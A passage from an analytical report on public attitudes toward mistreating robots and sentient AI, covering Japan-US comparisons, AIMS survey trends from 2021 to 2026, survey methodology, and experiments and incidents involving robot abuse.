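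Japanese participants found the acts less acceptable than American participants did, by a moderate 0.54 standard deviations. If the answers in each country roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would find the acts less acceptable than a randomly chosen American would about 65% of the time. The difference between the countries accounts for only about 7% of the variance, slightly less than in the example of the 80% and 50% groups.

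Ikari and colleagues' test statistics also imply that the Americans' answers had about 2.2 times the variance of the Japanese ones. Americans may disagree more with one another about harming robots, but some of the difference may come from how people use rating scales, since earlier research found that Japanese students chose midpoints more often than American students did.

A common explanation for the Japanese attitude is animism, the belief that everything is alive or has a soul. But the two samples did not differ significantly in animism. They differed in how it related to concern for robots, as these standardised regression coefficients show:

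| Trait | Link with concern for robots in the US | Link with concern for robots in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Animism | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| Human-centred belief | −0.22 | about −0.06 |
| Religious belief | −0.07 | +0.08 |

People with stronger animistic beliefs objected more to harming robots in Japan, but very slightly less in the United States. Leaving out the questions about divinity in nature made the animism scale fairer to Americans, but it may also have removed the kind of animism that differs most between the two countries.

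Human-centred belief puts humanity at the centre of the world and treats human well-being as its ultimate purpose. It was stronger in the United States, and Ikari and colleagues call it the main driver of the difference between the countries. The arithmetic gives this only modest support. Americans scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher on it, and multiplying that by the American coefficient of 0.22 gives 0.07, which is a small part of the total gap of 0.54. (The paper prints the Japanese coefficient as +0.06 while describing it as negative. The reported difference between the countries fits −0.06 better, so a minus sign has probably dropped out.)

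Religious belief had opposite effects in the two countries, but both were tiny and disappeared from the best-fitting model once it included animism and human-centred belief. The claim that religious people care less about robots is therefore a poor generalisation, even if religious Americans do care slightly less.

Ikari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about harming humans, so Japanese participants might simply have been stricter about bad behaviour of any kind. Future surveys could include a few matching acts toward a person and a dog, then compare how much less people object when the victim is a robot. The participants were aged 20 to 60 and thinking of humanoid robots, so the result may not hold for older people or for chatbots.

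Evidence from beyond these two countries is limited. In 2022, de Graaf and colleagues surveyed 439 people from the United States, Europe and Asia, an average of fewer than 150 per region. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked national samples in several countries about robot mistreatment. The evidence on politics, diet and change over time all comes from the United States.

### Will people divide for and against AI?

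Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute and works on AIMS, expects "a growing divide", not necessarily along party, age or national lines, between people who care for AI and people who "flat-out oppose it" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*). He points to people who already have AI friends or romantic partners as an early sign.

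The 2026 results do not yet fit neatly into two opposed camps. Among people with an opinion, 69% supported a global ban on developing sentient AI and 64% said that sentient AIs deserve respect. The figures add up to 133%, so if they also hold among people who answered both questions, at least 33% of those people gave both answers. The answers are consistent, since someone can think that nobody should create a machine that suffers and also that people should treat it decently if somebody does.

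Opinion on whether AI is dangerous has also become more united since 2021. The share who thought that AI may harm future generations rose from 69% to 82%, according to Gault, so the chance that two people with an opinion disagree fell from about 43% to 30%. The Sentience Institute also reports that Americans now feel less socially connected to AI. A small group that cares deeply about AI could still be growing while the national average falls, but there is no evidence of one in these figures.

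Correlations between answers give Anthis's expectation more support. In 2021, people who favoured bans on developing sentient AI were as concerned for sentient AIs as other people were. In the 2023 supplement, more cautious people tended to show less concern, which would be expected if opinions were starting to divide into two sides. But the supplement's different wording and focus on risk could also explain the change. In the same data, Pauketat and colleagues found no clear link between wanting AIs to be subservient to humans and either caution or concern, which makes the two sides less distinct.

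AI use and dislike of AI can both rise across a country even if the people who use AI most dislike it least. A national trend therefore can't show that heavy users are joining the opposition, though the line "The more people interact with AI, the more they dislike it" in Gault's article might suggest that they are.

A researcher could test the expectation properly by calculating the correlation between support for bans and concern about mistreatment in each of the five main waves, where the wording stayed the same. She could also track the shares of people who strongly agree and strongly disagree that AIs deserve respect. Both shares should rise if a divide is growing. If the public is only becoming less sympathetic, strong agreement should fall as strong disagreement rises.

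## Measuring change over time

In the five years since 2021, the share of Americans who say that sentient AIs deserve respect has fallen by 11 percentage points, and support for a ban on developing them has risen by about as much. It is less clear whether Americans agree with one another more than they did, because the same drop in sympathy can increase agreement on one question and reduce it on another.

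### The AIMS results from 2021 to 2026

The percentages below leave out people with no opinion, except in the last row, where "not sure" was one of the answers.

| Statement | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Variance in 2021 | Variance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 71% | – | 64% | 0.188 | 0.230 |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AIs | 59% | – | – | 51% | 0.242 | 0.250 |
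| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48% | – | – | 37% | 0.250 | 0.233 |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37% | 38% | – | 31% | 0.234 | 0.214 |
| Physically damaging sentient AIs without their consent is wrong | 68% | 65% | – | – | 0.218 | – |
| There should be a global ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 62% | 66% | 69% | 0.244 | 0.214 |
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 80% | – | – | 85% | 0.160 | 0.128 |
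| Some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 20% | 17% | 17% | 0.148 | 0.141 |

A dash marks a figure missing from the Sentience Institute's summaries, although the institute's website has question-by-question tables for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 wave has no column. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) confirms that the institute ran that wave but gives no results, and the written announcement of the 2026 results mostly compares the first wave with the last.

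The 2026 figures for the moral circle and legal rights come from Gault. He reports 63% for respect, while the Sentience Institute reports 64%. Both would be right if the exact figure were between 63.5% and 64% and Gault dropped the decimals.

Attitudes toward the acts of mistreatment themselves have the least data over time. Agreement that physical damage is wrong fell by less than three points between 2021 and 2023, which could easily be chance, and about 76% said in 2023 that torturing sentient AIs is wrong. The written announcement of the 2026 results mentions neither act. Fewer people now think AIs deserve respect, but it would be risky to infer that they have become more tolerant of these acts, because a person can lose respect for something and still object to torturing it.

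Although the figures for current sentience stayed flat, some related beliefs changed. In 2021, Americans rated the capacity of current AIs to experience emotions and to have feelings at about 34 out of 100. According to the Sentience Institute, more people saw AI as having these capacities in 2023, but by 2026 opinion had returned to its 2021 level. Comparing only the first and last waves would therefore have shown no change.

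### When less sympathy means more agreement

For a yes-or-no question, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who agree, so it peaks at 0.25 when the public splits evenly. The public has become more divided over whether AIs deserve respect, with the variance rising from 0.188 to 0.230 as the share who agreed fell toward 50%. On legal rights, the variance fell from 0.234 to 0.214 because the share in favor was already below 50% and fell further, so the majority against granting them has grown.

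If the share who agree goes from *p* to *q*, the variance changes by

(*q* − *p*)(1 − *p* − *q*)

For respect, this equals (0.64 − 0.749) × (1 − 0.749 − 0.64), or about +0.042. A fall in the share increases disagreement when the average of the two shares is above 50%, because the second bracket is then negative, and reduces it when the average is below 50%.

This explains why the four statements about sentient AIs give mixed results on convergence even though Americans' support for all of them fell. The chance that two randomly chosen people disagree rose for the statements on respect and welfare standards and fell for those on the moral circle and legal rights. The average across the four barely changed, from 45.7% to 46.4%, so overall agreement did not increase.

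With support for welfare standards at 51%, the public is about as divided as it can be. If support keeps falling, the public will begin to converge on rejecting such standards.

The answers about control have converged more clearly. The variance fell from 0.244 to 0.214 on the ban and from 0.160 to 0.128 on whether AIs should be subservient. Neither statement is about mistreatment, though. Someone can support a ban because she fears sentient machines or because she doesn't want anyone to create a being that suffers.

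A yes-or-no variance also ignores how strongly people agree. Suppose that answers to the respect question had changed like this on the six-point scale:

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Somewhat disagree | Somewhat agree | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First date | 5% | 8% | 12% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Later date | 4% | 8% | 24% | 34% | 20% | 10% |

In this invented case, agreement falls from 75% to 64%, as it did in AIMS, so the variance of the yes-or-no answers rises. But the variance on the full scale falls from about 2.2 to 1.5, because many people have moved toward the middle. More people are on opposite sides, but their views are closer together. Pauketat and colleagues' public raw data from AIMS would show whether anything like this happened in the earlier waves.

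### Could the fall in respect be chance?

Two samples will differ a little even if the public hasn't changed. To test the fall in respect, a researcher divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

With 1,232 people in 2021 and 1,344 in 2026, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. Dividing the 10.9-point difference by 1.8 gives a *z* of about 6, which is above the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

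That calculation overstates the precision of the result because it treats the samples as larger than they effectively were. After weighting, the 2021 sample was as precise as a random sample of 942 people. About 17% of respondents also had no opinion on such questions, which leaves roughly 780. If weighting and undecided people reduced the 2026 sample as much, its effective size is about 850. The standard error is then nearly 2.3 points and *z* is about 4.8. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 100,000 tries, so the fall is almost certainly real. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 15 points.

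With the same allowances, *z* is about 4.8 for the ban, 4.6 for the moral circle, 3.2 for welfare standards and 2.6 for legal rights. The evidence is weakest for the fall in support for legal rights. A *z* of 2.6 is convincing if the researcher chose the question in advance, but much less so if she picked it out of 86 because its answers had changed.

Small changes between survey waves can add up to a clear trend. Support for the ban rose by about four points between 2021 and 2023, by four more by 2024, and by three more by 2026. None of these changes is significant on its own, so a researcher who compared each wave only with the previous one would have missed the 11-point rise. Fitting a trend through all the waves at once is better.

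The test can't show which people moved, and some of the fall may come from undecided people making up their minds rather than supporters turning away. In 2021, if "no opinion" ran at its average rate, about 62% of everyone surveyed agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, 21% disagreed and 17% had no view. Suppose that everyone who agreed kept their view, but 14 of the 17 points with no view moved to disagreement. Then 62% would agree and 35% would disagree, and the published figure, which leaves out "no opinion" answers, would be 64%, the same as in 2026. This is an extreme case, since almost everyone without a view would have had to move to disagreement, but a milder version could account for part of the fall. Publishing the "no opinion" share for each wave would show how much.

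### New samples and returning respondents

AIMS surveys a new sample each time, so it measures only net change. An 11-point fall could mean that 11 people in every 100 moved from agreement to disagreement, or that 30 did and 19 others moved the opposite way. In the second case, nearly half the public switched sides, and many of the answers were probably never firm.

A panel would distinguish the two cases and measure change more precisely. Suppose opinion is evenly split and a researcher interviews 1,000 people at each date. With two separate samples, the margin of error for the change is about 4.4 points. If the same 1,000 people answer both times and their answers correlate at 0.5, the margin is about 3.1 points, because much of the random variation between people cancels out.

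The worst problem with panels is that people drop out. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 panel members agree at first that smashing a robot is wrong. Then 300 people leave, only half of whom had agreed. Of the 700 who remain, 550 agree, which is 79%, so agreement seems to have risen by nearly nine points although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this error by looking only at people who answered both times, but their opinions may still change differently from those of the people who left.

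Answering the questions can also change people's attitudes. Few Americans have had reason to consider whether a robot can be wronged, and someone who has spent half an hour on the subject may keep thinking about it afterwards. Their second set of answers would then be a poor guide to the views of people who have not taken the survey. A panel also gains no new young adults unless the researcher adds them.

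Researchers can combine the two designs by recruiting a new sample for every wave and reinterviewing a few hundred people from the previous wave. The new sample would measure current public opinion, and the repeat interviews would show how many people had switched sides since the previous wave.

### Generations that die and people who change their minds

Public opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind, because older generations die and younger ones with different views reach adulthood. Researchers call this cohort replacement, and they can estimate its effect separately from the effect of people changing their minds.

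Suppose older adults make up 60% of the public, and 50% of them condemn an owner who smashes his own robot, compared with 70% of younger adults. The share of the whole public that condemns him is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58%. Years later, the older generation makes up only 40% of the public, and the overall share has fallen to 55%.

The three-point fall understates how much people changed their minds, because generational replacement pushed the total in the other direction. If each generation had kept its original view, the total would have risen by four points, to 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70% = 62%. The actual total is 55%, so changes of mind must have lowered it by seven points.

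"Older" has to mean a fixed set of birth years here. If it meant everyone over 55, people would move into the older group as they aged, and the groups would contain different people at the two dates. The same mistake is easy to make with AIMS. Between 2021 and 2026, the group aged 18 to 34 loses five of its 17 birth years and gains five new ones. A researcher can avoid this by comparing people who were 18 to 34 in 2021 with people who were 23 to 39 in 2026.

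The sizes of the two effects can depend on which date is used as the baseline. Suppose condemnation fell from 50% to 40% in the older generation and from 70% to 65% in the younger one, which also gives a total of 55%. The generations were 20 points apart at the first date and 25 at the second. Replacement adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 points using the first gap and 0.2 × 25 = 5 using the second, so the effect of changed minds is −7 or −8. The usual compromise is to average the two results, which gives +4.5 for replacement and −7.5 for changed minds.

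Five years is too short for generational replacement to explain the fall in respect for sentient AIs. About four million Americans turn 18 each year and about three million adults die, out of roughly 260 million adults. Even if everyone who died between the 2021 and 2026 waves had agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, every new adult disagreed, and nobody else changed their mind, agreement would still have been about 68%, leaving migration aside. That is nearly four points above the actual figure.

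The replacement of people who died by new adults probably raised sympathy slightly. Mendelová found in the 2021 data that older people were less supportive of protecting AIs. If the new adults were 20 points more sympathetic than the people who died, replacement would have raised the total by one or two points. Sympathy among people who were adults at both dates would then have had to fall by slightly more than the published 11 points.

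Those people are also five years older, so ageing could explain some of the change. No statistical method can completely separate the effects of age, generation and date without an added assumption, because a person's age is always the date minus their year of birth. But ageing is slow and unlikely to cause a large change in five years. If every generation cooled by about the same amount, events between 2021 and 2026 would be the simplest explanation. With about 300 people aged 18 to 34 in a wave, the margin of error for one generation's change is about seven points, just small enough to detect a fall as large as the national one.

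The part of a trend that replacement doesn't explain also includes changes in what people imagine when they hear the question. The AIMS statements have kept the same wording, but AI is no longer just science fiction for people, as Jacy Reese Anthis told Gault. A respondent who pictured a film robot in 2021 and a customer-service chatbot in 2026 could give two different answers without changing her mind about either. Asking people what kind of machine they had in mind would help to distinguish changes in opinion from changes in what they imagine.

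### Convergence between countries

Countries can converge in two senses, which economists developed to study incomes. The spread narrows if the differences between countries get smaller, as measured, for example, by the standard deviation of their national levels. Countries with lower levels catch up if they rise faster than those with higher levels, though this does not always narrow the spread.

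Countries with lower figures can catch up with those with higher ones without the spread between countries narrowing. Suppose that 40% of the public condemns kicking a robot dog in one country, 50% in a second and 60% in a third, and that twenty years later the figures are 60%, 50% and 40%. The country that started lowest rose most and the one that started highest fell most, but the spread is the same because the two have changed places. If the spread does narrow, however, lower countries must on average have gained on higher ones.

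Survey error can make countries appear to converge when their attitudes have not changed. A country may score low at the first date partly because its sample included unusually few people who condemn the act. The next sample is unlikely to be as skewed, so the country's score will tend to rise and it will appear to have caught up. Countries that first scored high by chance will tend to appear to fall back for the same reason.

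Larger samples can also make differences between countries appear to shrink. Suppose the true standard deviation between countries stays at four percentage points. With 250 people per country and opinion near an even split, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so the observed standard deviation between countries is √(4² + 3.2²) = 5.1. If the next survey has 1,000 people per country, sampling error falls to 1.6 points and the observed figure to 4.3. The countries would seem to have become more alike because the sample grew. Researchers should therefore subtract the sampling variance at each date before comparing the spreads. They should also keep the same list of countries, since adding an unusual one can increase the spread even if attitudes haven't changed.

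In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Jackson and Medvedev analysed surveys of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that national values had moved apart. The gap widened most on values that emphasise tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Over the same period, the values of neighbouring countries became more similar. A claim that moral opinion is converging therefore has to specify the countries, since opinion can converge within Europe or East Asia while diverging worldwide.

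Their data don't cover robots, and nobody has yet asked the public in several countries the same questions about robot mistreatment at two different times. The comparison of Japan and the United States by Ikari and colleagues could serve as a first measurement if someone repeated it with the same 13 acts. Still, the wider record gives us a reason not to assume that people will come to share opinions about robots just because the same machines are sold everywhere.

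### Two readings of the 2023 results

Whether public opinion appears to have changed between the first two AIMS waves depends on the measure and the test. Pauketat and colleagues concluded in their report on the 2023 wave that public opinion was "largely consistent" with 2021. But Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary* lists moral concern among the attitudes that had significantly increased, and Pauketat repeated in January 2026 that moral concern for AI welfare had done so over those two years.

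"Moral concern" in the second reading appears to refer to an index called AI Moral Concern, which Pauketat and colleagues calculate by averaging people's ratings of concern for the eleven kinds of machine in AIMS. A separate index, AS Treatment ("AS" means "artificial sentience"), covers the statements about respect, the moral circle, physical damage, reprogramming and torture, plus one about whether AI welfare is one of today's most important social issues. The first index can rise while the second falls, and individual answers did move in opposite directions. In 2023 people reported somewhat more concern for particular machines, such as language algorithms, but were slightly less likely to say that sentient AIs deserve respect. Most of these shifts were too small to be significant.

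Readers who don't know about the index will probably take "moral concern increased" to include respect. The institute's summary makes this misreading more likely. It reports that 71% agreed in 2023 that sentient AIs deserve respect, and calls the willingness to protect them surprisingly high, but doesn't mention that 75% agreed in 2021.

The tests also differed. Pauketat and colleagues made 93 comparisons between the waves and, as in 2021, corrected for the number of comparisons. Nine results remained significant, including greater perceived threat from AI, more exposure to stories and information about AI, and more concern for animal-like companion robots. Of the eleven machines, these robots are the only one they name as showing a significant increase in concern.

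The usual form of this correction ranks the *m* results from least to most likely to be chance, and requires the *k*-th to have a probability of no more than 5% × *k*/*m*. If nine out of 93 passed, the tenth had a probability above 5% × 10/93, or about 0.5%. A result with a probability of 2% would fail in that list, but it would pass if it ranked fourth in a list of seven indexes, where the limit is 5% × 4/7, or 2.9%. The same data can support "no significant change" or "a significant increase" depending on how many other questions the researcher tests at the same time.

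Averaging several answers also makes change easier to detect, because some of the noise in them cancels out. Suppose concern for each of the eleven machines rose by a tenth of a point, each rating had a standard deviation of 1.3, and the ratings correlated with one another at 0.6. With AIMS's effective sample sizes, a single rating would give a *z* of about 1.7, which isn't significant, but the average of all eleven would give a significant *z* of about 2.2.

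Averaging can't be the whole explanation, since the 93 comparisons already included the indexes. The institute's summary mentions "preregistered predictions for multi-item measures", so the later analysis probably made fewer comparisons and corrected for them less severely. A shorter list is reasonable if the researchers chose it in advance, but it changes what the result means, because one index can rise significantly while most of the individual answers hardly change.

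"Largely consistent" is also easy to overread. The fall from 75% to 71% on respect gives a *z* of about 1.8, just short of significance, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of less than one point to a fall of more than seven, which is too wide to show that opinion was stable. Pauketat and colleagues wrote that only future data could tell whether such small changes were meaningful or lasting. In later waves, opinion on both respect and the ban continued in the direction it had begun to move by 2023.

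Another inconsistency concerns the ban. The summary by the Sentience Institute puts support for banning the development of sentient AI at 69% in 2023, whereas Pauketat and colleagues give 62% for that year in their report on the 2024 wave. The higher figure apparently comes from the one-off 2023 supplement. If a researcher put it into the main series, she would conclude that support jumped by 11 points in 18 months and then stopped growing. The main waves show a steady rise of two or three points a year. (The 20% who thought in 2023 that some AIs were already sentient may come from the supplement as well, but there the choice makes less difference.)

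### What happens when the survey panel changes

A false trend can also arise when researchers recruit respondents in a new way. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to the usual national sample of 1,099 people and, in the same two months, to 1,510 people from Prolific. They chose Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for traits such as age and sex. The two samples still differed significantly on 82% of the questions:

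| | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Think some current AIs are sentient | 17% | 11% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Average concern for the treatment of sentient AIs (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| Average perceived threat from AI (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |

Since the surveys ran at the same time, none of these differences can be due to a change in public opinion. But if the institute had used only Prolific in 2024, support for the ban would have appeared to rise from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and then fall to 57%. Readers would naturally have concluded that a brief scare after the release of ChatGPT had passed, when in fact support was still climbing.

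Switching panels could also produce the right result for the wrong reason. Prolific respondents showed less concern for AIs than the national sample, so a researcher who switched from the national sample to Prolific would have found falling sympathy. Sympathy did fall over the five years, but she would also have found that people felt less threatened by AI, when they had come to feel more threatened.

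Researchers have a strong incentive to switch to Prolific. In a discussion of the comparison by Pauketat and colleagues, one of them estimated that the national sample costs about 40% to 50% more than Prolific and may take twice as long to collect.

Weighting the Prolific sample to match the public doesn't solve the problem. The traits that Pauketat and colleagues examined, such as age, income, politics and exposure to AI, explained only about 4% of the difference in the AI Moral Concern index. The Prolific sample also showed less concern for the treatment of sentient AIs than the national one, even though it was more liberal and had more exposure to AI, which would lead one to expect more concern. Adjusting for all the measured traits would increase this gap from 0.19 points to about 0.42. Prolific participants evidently differ from other Americans in some way that these questions don't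 measure.

If a change of panel is unavoidable, the researcher should run the old and new panels side by side for at least one wave and measure the difference on each question. The 2024 comparison provides such a measurement. If a future Prolific survey found 60% support for the ban, adding the nine-point difference from 2024 would give an estimate of 69% for the national sample. The correction has a margin of error of about four points, which raises the margin for the estimate from about three points to five. It also assumes that the difference between the panels has stayed the same since 2024, which a second overlapping wave would test.

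A survey's sample can change gradually even when its recruiter stays the same. AIMS draws respondents from several companies' panels, including those of Ipsos, Dynata and Disqo, and how closely they match the census has varied. Weighting reduced the effective sample size by 24% in 2021 but by only 5% in 2023. The 2021 respondents were therefore less typical of the country before weighting, and 2021 is the baseline for every trend in the series. A simple check is to repeat the main comparisons starting from 2023. Respect still falls by seven points from that year, with a *z* of about 3.

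Comparing studies by different teams is an even worse way to measure change, because the panel, the wording and the scale all differ. In a paper published in 2020, Lima and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers supported protecting robots from cruelty, though their average answer was close to neutral. Five years later, Eriksson and colleagues found clearer disapproval of habitually insulting a voice assistant among Prolific participants. Comparing the two results would suggest that Americans had become more protective of machines, during a period when the AIMS respondents were becoming less protective.

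## Checking survey answers against conduct and law

It is easy to say in a survey that kicking a robot is wrong. Stepping in when somebody kicks one can mean arguing with a stranger, and refusing to kick one can mean disobeying a researcher or a boss. People may therefore condemn mistreatment more readily than they act against it. They may also treat robots better than their stated views suggest. Someone who thinks a robot is just an appliance may still hesitate to switch it off when it begs her not to.

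A gap between the share who condemn an act and the share who try to stop it doesn't prove the survey answers were insincere. Suppose 70 of 100 people tell a researcher that hitting a robot is wrong. A month later, each of the 100 watches an actor hit one, and 30 step in. If 28 of those 30 had condemned the act, then 40% of the people who condemned it stepped in, compared with 7% of the others, and the answers predicted conduct fairly well. If only 21 of the 30 had condemned it, the rate was 30% in both groups, and the answers didn't predict who would step in. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs both the answers and the conduct of the same people. Most experiments on robot abuse compare groups instead.

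### Reported anger and angry faces

Facial expressions are harder to fake than answers on a form. Yang and colleagues recorded both in a 2025 experiment. They randomly assigned 201 people to watch a clip of a spider robot, a two-legged robot or a humanoid being abused. Software tracked the participants' faces through their webcams and counted angry expressions lasting less than a second. Afterwards, participants rated their anger and guilt and described their views in their own words.

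| Average | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger on the questionnaire | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt on the questionnaire | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions per person | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The spider robot provoked the least anger on all the measures. People who saw the humanoid reported as much anger as those who saw the two-legged robot, but hardly showed any. The paper's summary overstates the result on guilt. It describes guilt as significantly higher for both of the other robots than for the spider, but the difference between the humanoid and the spider is not significant at the usual 5% level.

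Yang and colleagues suggest that the two-legged robot, which participants also found the eeriest, set off an unconscious reaction because it was neither clearly a machine nor clearly humanlike. A simpler explanation is that this robot fell repeatedly in its clip, and viewers may have winced each time.

The facial result may also depend on very few people. The average across all three clips was 0.16 expressions per person, so at least 84% of participants showed none. The total was about 32 expressions, and the reported standard deviation of 0.89 is too large for each to have come from a different person. The figures would fit one person with 12 expressions and 20 people with one each. If the person with 12 watched the clip of the two-legged robot, leaving her out would lower that clip's average from 0.42 to about 0.24.

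The questionnaire is the better evidence here, and it also shows how much people differ. Which clip people watched explained only about 8% of the variation in reported anger, and most of the rest came from differences between people who had watched the same clip.

Other researchers have measured physical reactions more directly. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) describes a 2013 study in which people showed more physiological arousal while watching a video of robot "torture" than while watching a friendly one, and also expressed concern for the robot. In a 2015 study that recorded electrical activity in the brain, people responded to pictures of a robot in painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger, much as they did to pictures of a human. These reactions make it less likely that people who report sympathy are only being polite. But someone can flinch at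 a film scene without thinking that anyone did wrong, so measuring physical reactions can't replace asking people whether mistreating a robot is wrong.

### When a researcher gives the order

The best-known early experiments on conduct tested whether people would hurt a robot when told to. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and in the most famous version 65% went up to the highest voltage. In 2005, Christoph Bartneck, who studies how people interact with robots, repeated the procedure with a robot as the victim, and every participant went up to the highest voltage.

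*Exploring the Abuse of Robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes a further experiment in which participants had to "kill" a small robot. Bartneck and Hu found that the robot's apparent intelligence significantly affected how destructive people were, but acknowledge that practical and methodological problems had compromised the data.

These results show that people are less inhibited about hurting robots than about hurting humans. They are poor evidence of what people think is acceptable, because participants were following instructions. Milgram's 65% obedience rate, likewise, doesn't show that most people approve of giving a stranger electric shocks. The obedience results also conflict less with the physiological ones than Küster and colleagues suggest, because people can obey despite being distressed, as many of Milgram's participants visibly were.

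How long people hesitate is more informative than whether they obey, because hesitation can vary even when everyone complies. When Bartneck and his colleagues asked people to switch off a talking robot in a 2007 experiment, they took 34.5 seconds on average if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. In 2018, Aike Horstmann and her colleagues had a small humanoid robot plead with 43 people not to switch it off, and 13 of them left it on. Some did so because the robot had asked, others because they were curious or afraid of making a mistake. The other 30 switched it off, which fits the finding by Eriksson and colleagues that people on average accept ending an AI that asks to continue.

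### Who steps in

Bystanders have more freedom than people under orders. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018), 48 participants watched an actor abuse a robot, and most intervened in some way. Participants reported more distress when the robot briefly shut down after the abuse than when it reacted emotionally or did not react.

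Tan and colleagues found that more participants reported intervening when an empathetic robot was abused than when an indifferent one was, but that more participants moved the robot in response to the abuse when it was indifferent. The reports may still be accurate, since people may have counted a spoken objection as intervening. But researchers relying on only one measure or the other would have reached opposite conclusions. The sample is also small. If it was split into two groups of 24, a difference between them would need to be about 28 percentage points to stand out from chance.

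In 2020, Connolly and colleagues reported an experiment in which someone mistreated a small yellow robot while other robots looked on. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, participants were more likely to step in when the other robots acted sad, but their survey answers showed no matching change.

The researchers distinguished strong interventions, such as physically stopping the abuse or saying "Don't do that", from weak ones, such as touching the robot afterwards to check that it was all right. The share of people who "intervened" therefore depends on which kinds count, just as the share who condemn an act in a survey depends on the question's wording. Motives can also be unclear. One example of a strong intervention was "Wait, did they tell us to shake it?", which could express concern for the robot or just a wish to follow the instructions.

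In an online study, *Can Robots Be Bullied?*, Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021) asked people about a case of robot bullying and a case of human bullying. Most described both as wrong, but they were less willing to intervene for the robot. The study measured only what people said they would do, so the gap in actual conduct could be larger or smaller.

### Children in a Japanese shopping centre

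People behave differently when they don't know they are in an experiment. In a study published in 2016, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues let children play freely with a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Some blocked its path, insulted it, kicked it or punched it. Over 13 days the researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot. Most saw it as humanlike, and about half thought it could perceive what they were doing.

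If those children meant what they said, believing that a robot can perceive abuse is not enough to prevent it, so abusing a robot doesn't show that someone thinks robots feel nothing. But the researchers interviewed only children who had been abusive, so the study can't show whether the same belief held others back. It also can't show what proportion of children abuse robots, and it provides little evidence about adults.

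### hitchBOT, delivery robots and driverless cars

hitchBOT was a talking robot that depended on strangers for lifts. It crossed Canada and travelled in Europe, but in August 2015 somebody destroyed it near the start of a trip across the United States. Küster and colleagues quote the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who was less surprised by the attack than by the sympathy from "thousands and thousands of people". Some apologised to the robot on Twitter.

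Thousands of people posted sympathy after one vandal attacked hitchBOT, but this does not show that the public overwhelmingly condemned the attack, because people who felt nothing had no reason to post. The attack also does not show how Americans regard robots, because many people who met hitchBOT did it no harm.

Reports of damage to newer machines have the same problem. People have kicked and tipped over delivery robots in several American cities. A crowd in San Francisco set fire to a driverless Waymo taxi in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. To judge whether such attacks are becoming more common, a researcher needs to know how many machines were on the street and how many people passed them.

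Suppose a company runs 100 delivery robots in a city and records 20 attacks in a year. It later runs 1,000 robots and records 100 attacks in a year. Attacks have risen fivefold, but the number per robot has halved. If each robot passes 500 people a day, the rate has fallen from one attack per 900,000 encounters to one per 1.8 million.

Even the lower rate would not show that nearly everyone respects robots, because most people leave parked scooters and vending machines alone too. A researcher would need to compare it with the rate of damage to other company property on the same streets, since only a difference would suggest that people treat robots specially. The researcher would also need to allow for detection. Many delivery robots and driverless cars carry cameras, so their owners probably notice attacks that a scooter's owner would miss.

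Motive matters as well. In 2018, a man in Chandler, Arizona, pointed a gun at a Waymo vehicle with a safety driver inside. He later told police that he hated the cars and mentioned a pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber had killed nearby, so his complaint was about danger to people. The Los Angeles fires took place during protests against immigration raids, and a large company's empty taxi may have been a convenient target for anger at the authorities or the technology industry. Someone who burns such a car could still object to a man beating his own robot dog. A survey can separate these motives by describing the same damage to two robots, one owned by a neighbour and the other by a large company. If people excuse only the attack on the company's robot, their hostility is toward the company.

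### How many people have seen robot abuse

Asking a sample of the whole public whether they have witnessed robot abuse avoids some of the problems of news reports. In the AIMS survey in late 2024, 4% of respondents had seen it directly and 13% had seen it in visual media. These groups may overlap, so between 13% and 17% had seen it in at least one of these ways. In the Prolific sample from the same months, Pauketat and colleagues found that 7% had seen it directly and 22% had seen it in media. Prolific participants, who supply much of the experimental evidence on this subject, are therefore more familiar with robot abuse than the public is.

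These figures show how many people report having seen abuse, not how often it happens. They can overcount attacks in public, where a hundred people may see the same one, and miss those that owners commit at home. The answers also depend on moral opinion, because a person who sees nothing wrong with kicking a robot may not consider it "abuse" and may say she has never seen any. If condemnation grew, reported sightings could rise even if people treated robots no differently. Asking whether respondents have seen someone "hit, kick or deliberately damage" a robot would largely remove the effect of moral opinion.

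The national figure of 4% has a margin of error of just over one percentage point. Repeating the question in a sample of the same size would detect a doubling to 8% but not a rise to 5%.

### Robots as property

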